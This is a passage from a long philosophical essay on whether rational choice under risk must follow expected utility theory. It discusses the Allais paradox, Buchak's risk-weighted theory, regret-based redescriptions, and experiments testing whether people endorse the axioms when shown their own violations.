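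Gustafsson does not claim that cyclic preferences are likely to harm anyone, or that avoiding them is useful. He thinks that whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on whether she happens to meet a dealer. This makes sense if the question is which preferences are rational, but a traveller who wants advice also needs to know how likely her cyclic preferences are to make her worse off, and how much effort it would take to remove the cycle.

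## Must a rational person weigh risks as expected utility requires?

Someone can rank all her options in one consistent order and still violate von Neumann–Morgenstern theory, because her ranking may break the independence axiom. Maurice Allais devised the best-known example in 1952. A person first chooses between gambles A and B, and then, separately, between C and D:

| | Chance of nothing | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
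|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| D | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

Many people choose A and D. If they maximise expected utility, and u(0), u(1) and u(5) are the utilities of the three outcomes, then:

A over B: u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5), so 0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5).

D over C: 0.90u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.89u(0) + 0.11u(1), so 0.11u(1) < 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5).

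These contradict each other whatever the utilities are, so we can't explain the choices by saying that the fifth million matters less than the first.

Let G be a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing. A gives an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and B gives an 11 per cent chance of G, and both give $1 million the other 89 per cent of the time. C gives an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and D gives an 11 per cent chance of G, but both give nothing the rest of the time. Under independence, what happens in the shared 89 per cent should not affect the choice within either pair, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

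Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, reports that 46 per cent of answers to Allais's questionnaire violated expected utility, and that the rate in five later experiments ranged from 27 to 61 per cent. Random slips would not explain why most violators chose A and D and few chose B and C. The students in Dembo and colleagues' budget experiment departed much less from independence than from the other requirements, so Allais may have found a case where violating independence is unusually tempting.

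### What Allais was arguing

Mongin shows that Allais meant his example to address whether a rational person should follow expected utility theory, although people now usually cite it as evidence that the theory describes behaviour badly. At a conference in Paris in May 1952, the economist Paul Samuelson and Savage defended the theory against a small French group led by Allais. Samuelson readily gave it up as a description of real people, and only Milton Friedman made a sustained defence of it in that role, so Allais had no need to refute it as a description.

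In 1953, Allais proposed that rationality under risk requires only that a person have an ordering of the options, use objective probabilities where they exist, and prefer better chances of better prizes. These requirements do not imply expected utility. Since a defender of expected utility could reply that Allais had just picked a definition that suited him, he also proposed an "experimental definition of rationality", based on how people whom everyone considers rational actually choose. He claimed that very prudent people among them choose A and D.

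Mongin distinguishes two conclusions that Allais might have drawn. The weaker is that a rational person may choose A and D, and the stronger is that some people would be irrational to choose otherwise. Allais was tempted by the stronger one, but to support it he would have to show that a person's considered rules of conduct allow only A and D. Her liking for certainty gives her a reason to choose A and D, but it doesn't make the alternatives irrational.

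A less famous example from the same conference does not depend on certainty at all. The French engineer Morlat offered these gambles, again in two separate pairs:

| | Guillotine | 1,000 francs | 2,000 francs | 1,000,000 francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, cautious | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0 |
| First pair, bold | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Second pair, cautious | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Second pair, bold | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

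In both pairs, the bold gamble raises the risk of death by one percentage point and replaces an even chance of 2,000 francs with an even chance of a million, so independence requires the same choice in both. Morlat reported that many reasonable people chose the cautious gamble in the first pair and the bold one in the second, because 49 and 50 per cent seem much the same risk of death. This is a weaker case than Allais's, since one extra death in a hundred is the same loss in both pairs, and it is hard to see why someone already in danger should care less about it.

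### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

Expected utility theory can represent a cautious person only by giving her a utility function in which each additional unit of a good adds less utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains what this misses with an example of two coffee drinkers. One can't tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys each cup equally, but won't give up a guaranteed cup unless the possible gain is large. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between none and two, and the theory has to represent them in the same way, although their reasons differ.

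The economist Matthew Rabin found a related difficulty. Suppose a person would turn down a coin toss that loses her $100 or wins her $110, however rich or poor she is. If she maximises expected utility, her utility function must flatten so quickly that she would also turn down a coin toss that loses her $1,000 or wins her any sum, even a billion dollars. Plenty of people would refuse the first bet, but hardly anyone would refuse the second.

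A review of the philosopher Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives three possible responses to Allais. One can reject expected utility, call the choices irrational, or describe the outcomes differently so that the choices fit. Buchak rejects expected utility. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, she makes a person's attitude to risk a third component of rational choice, alongside utilities and probabilities.

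Her theory represents that attitude by a risk function r, which turns the probability of doing at least a certain amount better into a weight. The function runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls. If we list a gamble's outcomes from worst to best as x₁, …, xₙ, with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its *risk-weighted expected utility* is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

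We start with the value of the worst outcome, which is the least she can get. We then add the value of each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is her probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement she has an even chance of getting counts for only a quarter of its value.

Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, describes Alice and Bob, who value every cent equally and agree that a coin is fair. Alice would pay up to 50 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on heads, and Bob would pay at most 10 cents. In Buchak's theory they differ only in their attitude to risk, and Bob's risk function has r(0.5) = 0.1.

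Now take someone whose utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, and whose risk function is r(p) = p²:

| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.89 + 0.10 × 2 = 1.09 | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.11² = 0.0121 |
| D | 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 | 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 |

She should take B and D according to expected utility, but she takes A and D according to risk-weighted expected utility, as many people do. The riskier gamble in each pair gives her a 10 per cent chance of an extra unit of utility, which she weights at 0.01, but lowers her chance of winning anything by one percentage point. In the first pair, the drop from 100 to 99 per cent reduces the gamble's risk-weighted expected utility by 0.0199, which outweighs the 0.01 gain, while in the second, the drop from 11 to 10 per cent reduces it by only 0.0021.

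Buchak's theory gives every gamble a number, so it keeps completeness and transitivity and drops only independence. Economists call this family of theories *rank-dependent*, because the weight of an outcome depends on its place in the order from worst to best. John Quiggin proposed an early one in 1982. Most economists have used them to describe behaviour, while Buchak defends hers as a norm. These theories replace independence with a weaker principle that applies only when all the gambles rank the possible events in the same order. It doesn't apply to Allais's choices, because the shared 89 per cent gives the middle result in B and the worst result in C.

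Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, doubt that Buchak's theory explains Allais's choices. A million dollars is not a final outcome, because the life that follows can still go well or badly. They argue that on one natural way of including this uncertainty, the theory implies that people seek risk in Allais's gambles instead of avoiding it. Suppose, as an invented example, that ordinary luck will raise or lower the person's utility by 1 with equal chance, whatever she wins. A now leads to 0 or 2, with a risk-weighted value of 0.5² × 2 = 0.5. B leads to outcomes from −1 to 3, with a risk-weighted value of about 0.54. She now prefers B, because A no longer offers certainty. Someone who applies Buchak's theory to her whole life may therefore find that it recommends the riskier option in both pairs.

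### Outcomes that never occur together

Samuelson defended independence with the argument that a person never gets two of a gamble's outcomes together. Savage gave the argument a concrete form by having a lottery with 100 tickets decide the prizes. With the prizes used here, it looks like this:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
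| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, her choice makes no difference in either pair. If one of the first 11 comes up, A gives the same as C and B gives the same as D. So it seems she should choose either A and C or B and D.

As Mongin recounts, the economist Ole Hagen objected in 1972 that Savage had picked a convenient arrangement. If we put D's $5 million on tickets 91 to 100 instead, the two pairs no longer match once we remove the shared tickets. Mongin thinks this exposes Savage's reasoning as specious, but the objection doesn't seem strong. Moving the prize leaves its probability at 10 per cent, so a person who cares only about prizes and their odds must value D equally in both arrangements. Savage can therefore use the arrangement that makes his point more clearly.

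A better reply is to deny that she should ignore tickets 12 to 100. Allais thought that the chances in a gamble can complement each other. In A, unlike in C, those 89 tickets complete a guarantee, which makes the gamble as a whole better even though no single prize is better. Buchak also holds that a person may care how her possible outcomes compare with one another, which she can't judge by looking at them one at a time.

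The economist Mark Machina gives an example in which violating independence seems clearly reasonable. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would slightly rather give it to Ben than to Abbie, but she would most like to toss a coin. Independence implies that since she prefers giving the treat to Ben over giving it to Abbie, she should also prefer giving it to Ben over tossing a coin. Yet she prefers the toss because it is fair, and neither result of the toss includes that fairness.

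### Changing one's mind after the draw

Violating independence can also lead someone to abandon her own plans. Suppose that tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million, but if one of the first 11 comes up, she may choose between $1 million and the gamble G. The person with r(p) = p² plans to take the million, because she prefers A to B, and planning to take the million amounts to choosing A, while planning to take G amounts to choosing B. But if ticket 7 comes up, G is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the million is worth 1, so she takes G.

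If she preferred the million at that point, she would have the opposite problem when tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing. She would plan to choose G before the draw, because she prefers D to C, but would then take the million.

If she foresees that she will take G, she would pay a little before the draw to have the choice removed. She would then be paying for a sure million that she could have had for free by turning down G.

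She would also refuse free information. Suppose she must choose between A and B, and someone offers to tell her first whether the winning ticket is one of the first 11. If she learns that it is, she will choose B. If she learns that it isn't, she will get $1 million whichever she chooses. Listening therefore gives her the same outcomes as choosing B, and since she prefers A, she would rather choose A without knowing. Few people would think it sensible to avoid relevant facts in this way, and this seems the most uncomfortable consequence of the theory.

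Machina replies that the risks a person has already run can still matter. When the mother's coin lands in Ben's favour, she gives him the treat without tossing again, even though she preferred a toss to giving it to him outright. She hasn't changed her mind, because the toss has already made the result fair. By the same reasoning, the person holding ticket 7 is in a different position from someone who was only ever offered a choice between the million and G.

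This is convincing for the mother, but less so for the gambler. Once ticket 7 has come up, tickets 12 to 100 can make no further difference to her, and it is unclear what difference they have already made. Her other option is resolute choice. Unlike the traveller with cyclic preferences, she ranks all her plans, so she can choose the best one and keep to it. This means rejecting decision-tree separability, as any resolute person does.

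### The argument from averages

There is also a practical argument for expected utility, at least for gambles that people face many times. Suppose a bet costs 40p and pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads, for an average gain of 10p. Someone who takes the bet 100 times makes money unless the coin lands heads 40 times or fewer, and the chance of that is less than 3 per cent. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that the argument also covers series of different gambles, if they are independent and none is too extreme.

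Many of the most important gambles don't fit those conditions. Imagine startups that each have a 20 per cent chance of returning ten times an investment and otherwise return nothing. If an investor puts everything she has into one startup after another for ten rounds, she has about one chance in ten million of having anything left. If she instead has a fresh £100,000 to invest each year and never reinvests her winnings, she has about an 89 per cent chance of doing at least as well as by keeping the money in the bank. The average return on each bet is the same in both cases. Average monetary return is therefore a bad guide when one loss can prevent all later bets, though a defender of expected utility can say that the investor's utility function should already reflect this.

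Allais's choice is different because it comes only once. A person who gets nothing from B doesn't have another 99 rounds to make up for it.

The argument from averages doesn't clearly count against Buchak's theory even when gambles repeat. Someone with r(p) = p² who values every pound equally would turn down a single 40p bet, because she values it at −15p. But if she considers 100 such bets as one package, she values the package at about £7.20 and accepts it, because she is very unlikely to lose overall. Buchak's theory and expected utility theory therefore both advise her to accept the package. They disagree about a small bet only if she considers it on its own, and someone who expects many more small bets has good reason not to.

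### Describing the outcomes differently

A defender of expected utility can also accept the choices of A and D by arguing that Allais left out regret. A person who gets nothing from B knows that she turned down a sure million, and she may regret it for years. If she gets nothing from D, she would probably have got nothing from C too. So "nothing" in B is a worse outcome than "nothing" in D, and choosing A and D no longer contradicts expected utility.

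The regret may have to be severe. If $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, "nothing and regret" must have a utility below −9 for A to beat B, so the regret has to be more than nine times as bad as the million is good. If $5 million has a utility of only 1.15, anything below −0.5 is enough. Regret is therefore a plausible explanation for some people who choose A and D, but not for all of them.

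*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a case that regret can't explain. A dying man makes the choices for his children, the draw happens after he dies, and nobody will ever tell them about it. He may still want the sure prize. We could include the risk in the outcome as well, by describing the bad result as "nothing, after taking an avoidable risk".

As with cycles, though, we could explain away any pattern of choices this way, and the axioms would then forbid nothing. The textbook accepts this but points out that we often have independent evidence of what people want. For example, we know that players in a world chess championship want to win, so we can tell when they play badly. This answer is reasonable for someone who wants to explain behaviour, but less helpful to someone who hoped to learn from the axioms whether her attitude to risk is rational.

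In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposed the same kind of limit as Gustafsson, counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. On this view, we can't apply the axioms to Allais's choices until we have decided, on other grounds, whether it is rational to care about regret or avoidable risk.

Richer descriptions also make completeness harder to accept. Suppose one outcome is "Ben gets the treat without any lottery". To measure its utility by von Neumann's method, we would have to ask the mother to compare something with a lottery that has this outcome as a prize. No such lottery is possible, so she is hardly irrational if she has no view about it. The same problem arises for "nothing, after turning down a sure million", which can't be a prize in a lottery where no sure million was offered.

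Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, develop this approach formally. In their theory, the utility of a choice depends on both what happens and what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. They prove that such preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if we count both as part of the outcome, though the preferences can violate the axioms if we count only what happens. The theory can explain a version of Allais's choices in which people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000.

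An example from the critics Gelman and Mikhaeil shows how much such a theory allows. A person must play Russian roulette with either a one-in-six or a one-in-seven chance of death. Suppose that surviving only because she chose the safer gun counts half as much as surviving only because she chose the more dangerous one. If the two guns' results are independent, the safer gun scores 0.5 × 1/7, or about 0.07, and the other scores 5/42, or about 0.12. Under such a theory, she should therefore choose the more dangerous gun.

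Gelman and Mikhaeil take this as a sign that the approach is incoherent. Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers make sense for a judge who can impose cash bail, which slightly reduces the chance that a defendant is arrested again. A judge who minds causing harm more than failing to prevent it might release the defendant. This is a fair defence of the theory's consistency. But the axioms allow the roulette player's preferences as well as the judge's, so they can't be used to tell sensible preferences from absurd ones.

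Their result also requires a demanding form of completeness. The decision-maker has to rank every combination of choices and possible results, including policies that nobody could carry out because they depend on knowing how the untaken option would have turned out. When Koch and colleagues translate the preferences back into a ranking of actual results, transitivity can fail if the ranking depends on which alternatives were available, as it can in regret theory.

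Schwarz, a philosopher who favours keeping the expected utility rule, suggests restricting the utility function instead, so that it can include regret or risk but not just anything. He reports that Mongin and Jean Baccelli object that this would be "utterly unpractical" for models of regret.

### Risks that no prize can justify

Continuity has had fewer critics than independence. It requires a person to accept some nonzero risk of death to gain a penny, but she can still refuse a risk of one in a trillion.

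Her preferences could then be *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary. She first compares two options by their chance of death, and considers money only if those chances are exactly equal. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies independence. No single utility number can represent it, but a pair of numbers can, one for survival and one for money.

Such preferences are consistent, but they would be very hard to live by. Almost anything a person does slightly changes her chance of dying, so two options would hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, and money would hardly ever count. Neither would friendship or music, if they also came second. Most people who say that no amount of money is worth a risk of death probably mean a risk large enough to notice.

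An outcome of infinite value causes the opposite difficulty. In Pascal's wager, eternal life with God is infinitely good, so any chance of it, however small, outweighs every finite pleasure. This also violates continuity, because no gamble with any chance of eternal life could be only as good as a pleasant afternoon.

### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Even when every outcome has a finite value, a very small probability of a very large payoff can determine a decision. Suppose a person can have a utility of 1 for sure, or a gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance of a utility of ten billion and otherwise 0. The gamble has an expected utility of 10, so she must take it if she maximises expected utility, although she will almost certainly get nothing.

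In von Neumann–Morgenstern theory, however, the figure of ten billion must come from her own preferences. It means that she finds the sure thing exactly as good as a one-in-ten-billion chance of the prize. If she would refuse the gamble even at one in a billion, the prize is worth less than a billion to her, and the theory doesn't require her to take the gamble. Describing a wonderful prize is therefore not enough to show that the theory requires her to gamble.

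The objection is stronger if we can measure value in some other way. Suppose a doctor thinks that saving ten billion people is ten billion times as good as saving one, and uses these values as her utilities. She must then let one patient die for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving ten billion people. To avoid this, she could put an upper limit on utility. If saving one person has a utility of 1 and no outcome has a utility above a million, a one-in-a-billion chance of any outcome is worth at most 0.001. But near the limit, saving another billion people would add almost nothing, which is hard to accept if each of their lives matters as much as the first patient's.

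Some philosophers would treat very small probabilities as zero, an idea the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Nicolaus Bernoulli in the eighteenth century. Bernoulli also invented the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite, yet few people would pay much to play. If we ignore the very long runs of tails, the expected winnings are modest.

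Ignoring small chances causes trouble because we can divide almost any event into unlikely parts. Suppose a lottery has ten million tickets, each with a different valuable prize, and a woman ignores chances below one in a million. If she considers the prizes separately, she ignores all of them and concludes that a free ticket is worthless, although she is certain to win something. She needs a rule for grouping the prizes, and different groupings can give different answers.

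Buchak's theory gives small chances less weight without ignoring them. With r(p) = p², the one-in-a-billion chance of ten billion units of utility is worth only a hundred-millionth of a unit, so the doctor would save her patient. But she would still have to take the gamble if the prize were larger than a billion billion units.

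## Do people accept the axioms when shown their own violations?

Savage violated his own theory when Allais put choices of this kind to him in 1952. He later thought them over, reversed one of his preferences and wrote that he had "corrected an error", though Allais did not think Savage's original preferences were mistaken.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed in 2010, which lets each person judge whether her own choices are rational. Her choices are irrational for her if she wants to change them after someone explains the axiom and shows her how they violate it. If she stands by them, they are rational. The same pair of choices can therefore be irrational for Savage and rational for Allais.

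This matters because defenders of the ideal say people do better by their own standards when they follow it more closely. That claim is hard to maintain about someone who understands exactly where she departs from the theory and doesn't want to change.

### Arguing with the subjects

In 1968, MacCrimmon gave people decisions designed to make them violate the axioms, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. People often change their answers in such experiments, but perhaps partly from embarrassment at having an expert on decisions point out a problem.

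In 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical choices like Allais's. Those who had violated independence then read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for violating it. When they chose again, violating independence was still the most common pattern.

In a study published in 2024, Humphrey and Kruse repeated the experiment with 147 people and real money. At first, 60 people violated the axiom and 87 obeyed it. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of the 60 switched to obeying it. After reading Allais's, 33 of the 87 switched to violating it, so the number of people violating the axiom hardly changed. Herweg and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Humphrey and Kruse also found that people often kept to their violations.

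Savage's argument persuaded 53 per cent of its readers, while the opposing argument persuaded 38 per cent. But nobody read both arguments, and some of the people who changed their minds might have changed them back after reading the other one. If they had, the result under Gilboa's standard would depend on when the experimenter stopped.

### Choosing the rules first

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules they wanted to follow before showing them any violations. The 110 subjects, mostly Ohio State undergraduates, saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Under the transitivity rule, for example, if a subject chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters would choose A over C for her. She could adopt the rule or make that last choice herself, and her decision could affect her pay.

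The subjects then chose between actual lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because they tend to produce violations. Whenever a subject violated a rule she had adopted, she saw the rule and her choices side by side. She could change the choices, give up the rule, do both, or do neither.

The six rules included transitivity, independence and monotonicity, which requires people to prefer better odds of better prizes. Branch independence, which is related to independence, requires that a choice between two lotteries stay the same when a part they share is replaced with another shared part. "Dropping options" requires a person who chooses lottery A from three to still choose it when one of the others is removed. "Repetition" requires her to make the same choice each time she faces the same options.

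| Rule | Subjects who adopted it | Conflicts left standing | Rule given up | Choices changed to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 83% | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Independence | 83% | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Monotonicity | 90% | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 41% | 0% | 55% |
| Dropping options | 83% | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Repetition | 85% | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| All six | about 85% | 37% | 13% | 47% |

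In the few remaining cases, subjects changed both the rule and their choices, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.

To check that people weren't just adopting every rule they were shown, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of transitivity, for instance, was to choose C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. Only about 10 per cent of subjects adopted a typical opposite. When their choices conflicted with an opposite they had adopted, they gave up the rule in 35 per cent of cases and changed their choices to fit it in 20 per cent.

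Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the subjects' own standards. Adopting a rule didn't help people follow it. They violated the rules they had adopted 30 per cent of the time and the rules they had declined 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What the subjects corrected

The high rate of correction for transitivity is less impressive than it seems, because most of the violations look like slips or close calls. Nielsen and Rehbeck's appendix lists 41 conflicts with the transitivity rule, and 32 of them came from a single set of questions. Subjects compared one gamble with six sure amounts, from $14 to $16.50, at different points in the experiment. Someone who took $15 instead of the gamble, but later took the gamble instead of $15.50, had violated transitivity, assuming she prefers more money to less. Subjects corrected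 22 of these 32 cases.

Only nine conflicts were cycles among three lotteries of the kind that regret theory predicts. Subjects corrected five, gave up the rule in two and left two as they were. Nine cases are far too few to show how people respond when they have a reason for their cycle.

In the question closest to Allais's, people chose between $10 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $13.50, and then between a 25 per cent chance of $10 and a 20 per cent chance of $13.50. Of the 37 people who had adopted independence and then violated it here, 11 changed their choices to fit the rule (as Savage did), 4 gave up the rule and 21 left the conflict unresolved.

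It would be wrong to count those 21 people as siding with Allais, however. Subjects also left about half of their conflicts with monotonicity standing, and it is hard to see what reason they could have had. One of these questions offered the following lotteries:

| | Lowest prize | Middle prize | Highest prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse lottery | 10% chance of $1.25 | 5% chance of $9 | 85% chance of $9.75 |
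| Better lottery | 5% chance of $1.25 | 5% chance of $1.50 | 90% chance of $9.75 |

The better lottery halves the chance of getting only $1.25 and raises the chance of the top prize, but the worse one looks attractive because two of its three prizes are large. Of the 59 people who adopted monotonicity and then chose the worse lottery, 27 left the conflict unresolved after an explanation. They may not have understood the explanation, or may not have thought a few cents worth the trouble.

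Some subjects probably left conflicts unresolved because they were tired. Subjects left 31 per cent unresolved the first time they could revise choices under a given rule, and 40 per cent the last time. In another version of the experiment, which charged subjects $1 for making a choice themselves and so led them to adopt more rules, the share rose from 33 to 65 per cent.

An online experiment with 500 people, which tested only independence, raises a more serious doubt. Of the subjects, 75 per cent adopted independence and 25 per cent adopted its opposite. When a choice conflicted with independence, subjects changed the choice to match the rule 31 per cent of the time, and they did so equally often when a choice conflicted with the opposite rule. At least in this group, then, changing a choice to fit a rule is little evidence that the rule is a good one.

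The online subjects also took a test of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they gave it up. Those who scored above average did the two about equally often. If violations of independence were errors that careful thought removes, one would expect the high scorers to favor independence more than the low scorers. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that this is only a correlation, and the low scorers may just have been less sure of their original choices.

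### A design that makes it easier to refuse

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the original design favoured the axioms. Any sensible rule looks good next to an absurd opposite. The coloured circles didn't show why anyone might want to break a rule, and only people who had adopted a rule could reconsider it. They therefore ran a new experiment at the University of Bonn with four rules, which they called "choice assistants", and no opposites. All subjects could revise any of their decisions, including choices that had caused no conflict, and they saw all their choices under a rule together.

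The researchers also changed how most subjects saw the lotteries. In this example, the columns are events with the stated chances:

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20 per cent chance of €30, but the first gives a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second only 38 per cent, so monotonicity requires choosing the first. Yet if the outcome falls in the last column, the first lottery gives nothing and the second gives €30. Someone might choose the second to avoid that regret.

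Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the subject corrected it and endorsed the rule at the end, and as intentional if she kept violating the rule and did not endorse it. With 237 subjects and four rules, there were 948 cases. About a quarter of them were either mistakes or intentional violations, and about 70 per cent of that quarter were intentional. In most of the other cases, the subject had never violated the rule.

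They also classified the subjects, and fewer than half fitted a clear category. Of those who did, 24 per cent never violated a rule, 24 per cent made only mistakes, and 52 per cent (about 23 per cent of all subjects) made only intentional violations. The share who reject at least one rule may be higher, because anyone who corrected one violation but stood by another went into the unclear group.

Fewer subjects intentionally violated transitivity than these totals suggest. By the same definitions, about 13 per cent of all subjects knowingly kept a cycle and declined the rule against it, even though the design made refusal easy. The figure for branch independence was about 24 per cent.

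### Why the two experiments disagree

Regret doesn't seem to explain the difference, although Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries to provoke it. They gave another 112 people the same lotteries in the plain format that Nielsen and Rehbeck had used, which didn't show what the other lottery would have paid. Nobody violated monotonicity in that format, but for the other three rules, the share of classifiable violations that were intentional was about as high as before. For transitivity it was 83 per cent, compared with 73 per cent when subjects could see what the other lottery would have paid.

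Counting only people who had adopted a rule at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, made a much bigger difference. When the researchers did this, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule, including a fall from 73 to 43 per cent for transitivity.

This restriction removed many people in Bonn because fewer had adopted the rules. Only 68 per cent adopted transitivity, compared with 83, and 40 per cent adopted branch independence, compared with 82. The absence of absurd opposites may explain the lower rates, but Herweg and colleagues did not test that change separately, and they also explained the rules differently.

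Counting everyone includes people who rejected a rule from the start, but some of the violations counted as intentional may not be. In about 71 per cent of the intentional cases, the subject had never adopted the rule. A subject could be counted in that group for declining the rule, violating it, and then changing nothing. Herweg and colleagues see this as a clear case of deliberate refusal. It could be, but she may have declined the rule because she likes making her own choices or expected to follow it anyway, and she may have changed nothing because she was tired after choosing between lotteries for over an hour.

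The share of violations counted as mistakes depends heavily on how one treats people who do nothing when shown their violations. Nielsen and Rehbeck classify them as unresolved, while Herweg and colleagues count many of them as rejecting the axiom.

### Reconsidering retirement choices

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. They broke independence down into six simpler axioms, showed students pairs of their own choices that should have matched under one of these axioms but didn't, and asked whether it made sense for the choices to differ. They never asked the students to adopt a rule. To measure how readily people change an answer just because someone asks about it, they also showed students choices that already matched.

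The students revised inconsistent choices to make them match 46 per cent of the time, but revised choices that already matched in only 1.9 per cent of cases. Among the 237 students who returned for a second session a few weeks later, inconsistencies fell from 22.4 per cent of the possible total at the start to 8.4 per cent at the end. Cycles fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent.

Cycles fell partly because of the method. Students with a cycle could number the options from best to worst, and no such numbering can contain a cycle. They could also tick a box to decline to rank the options, and they left about 27 per cent of the cycles unrevised. When Benjamin and colleagues asked why, the most common answer was "I don't know what I prefer", at 46 per cent, while 15 per cent said the options were equally good.

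Reconsidering did not reduce violations of the axiom that a person's choice at a given point should not depend on whether she turned down another option to get there. Students violated it in 13.9 per cent of possible cases at the start and 14.2 per cent at the end. The axiom closely resembles decision-tree separability, which Gustafsson needs for his money pumps and which Thornley's rule for people with incomplete preferences violates. Most students complied with the axiom without prompting, but some chose in line with the view that past options matter.

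### Mistakes that nobody notices

People might also stand by a choice because they have misjudged the lottery and still haven't noticed. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of choice under risk, predicts that people overvalue small chances. They pay more than $1 for a 1 per cent chance of $100, and more than $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $100, as the blog Data Colada explains. Most economists treat this as an attitude to risk.

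Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether people misvalue lotteries because of their attitudes to risk. His subjects valued lotteries and riskless "mirrors" of them. The mirror of a 10 per cent chance of $25 pays 10 per cent of $25, or $2.50, for certain, so attitudes to risk can't affect its value. Yet they misvalued the mirrors in the same ways as the lotteries, often just as strongly, and the people who misvalued one tended to misvalue the other. Oprea concludes that much of the behaviour that theories of risk try to explain comes from mistakes in valuing complicated things.

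Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, re-analysed his data and attributed his result to a confusing experiment. The match between lotteries and mirrors came from the 75 per cent of subjects who made errors on the comprehension questions. Those subjects also violated monotonicity 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. Some of them may have mistaken the mirrors for lotteries, which would explain why their answers matched.

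Even without this problem, finding the same pattern in both tasks would not show that it is a mistake in both. A person may overvalue a mirror because she finds it confusing, but pay extra for a lottery ticket because she enjoys the chance of a large prize. Complexity is also unlikely to explain why someone chooses the sure million in Allais's example, since a certain million is easy to understand.

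### The axiom that nobody offered

Neither Nielsen and Rehbeck nor Herweg and colleagues asked subjects whether they accept completeness. In both experiments, subjects had to choose one lottery from every set and could not say they were indifferent or undecided. Benjamin and colleagues assumed completeness too, though they let students decline to rank the options in a cycle.

Completeness would be difficult to add to these designs. An experimenter can apply transitivity for a subject because her earlier choices determine which option the rule requires. Completeness requires only that she have some ranking of A and B, so it doesn't determine which option the experimenter should select for her.

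The gap also makes the results for transitivity harder to interpret, because forced choices can make incomplete preferences look cyclic. A participant who picked arbitrarily between two lotteries may happily change that pick to remove a cycle. Nielsen and Rehbeck would record that she had corrected a mistake, but she might accept transitivity for the preferences she has and see nothing wrong with having no preference between some lotteries. The students who wouldn't rank their options because they didn't know what they preferred may have been in this position.

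To find out, researchers would have to show people the gaps in their own preferences, for example by slightly improving one option and pointing out that they still can't choose. They would then have to explain why some theorists think a rational person has no such gaps, and ask people whether they want to fill theirs. Without such an experiment, evidence that people endorse the other axioms can't support the theory as a whole.

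### Can endorsement justify an axiom?

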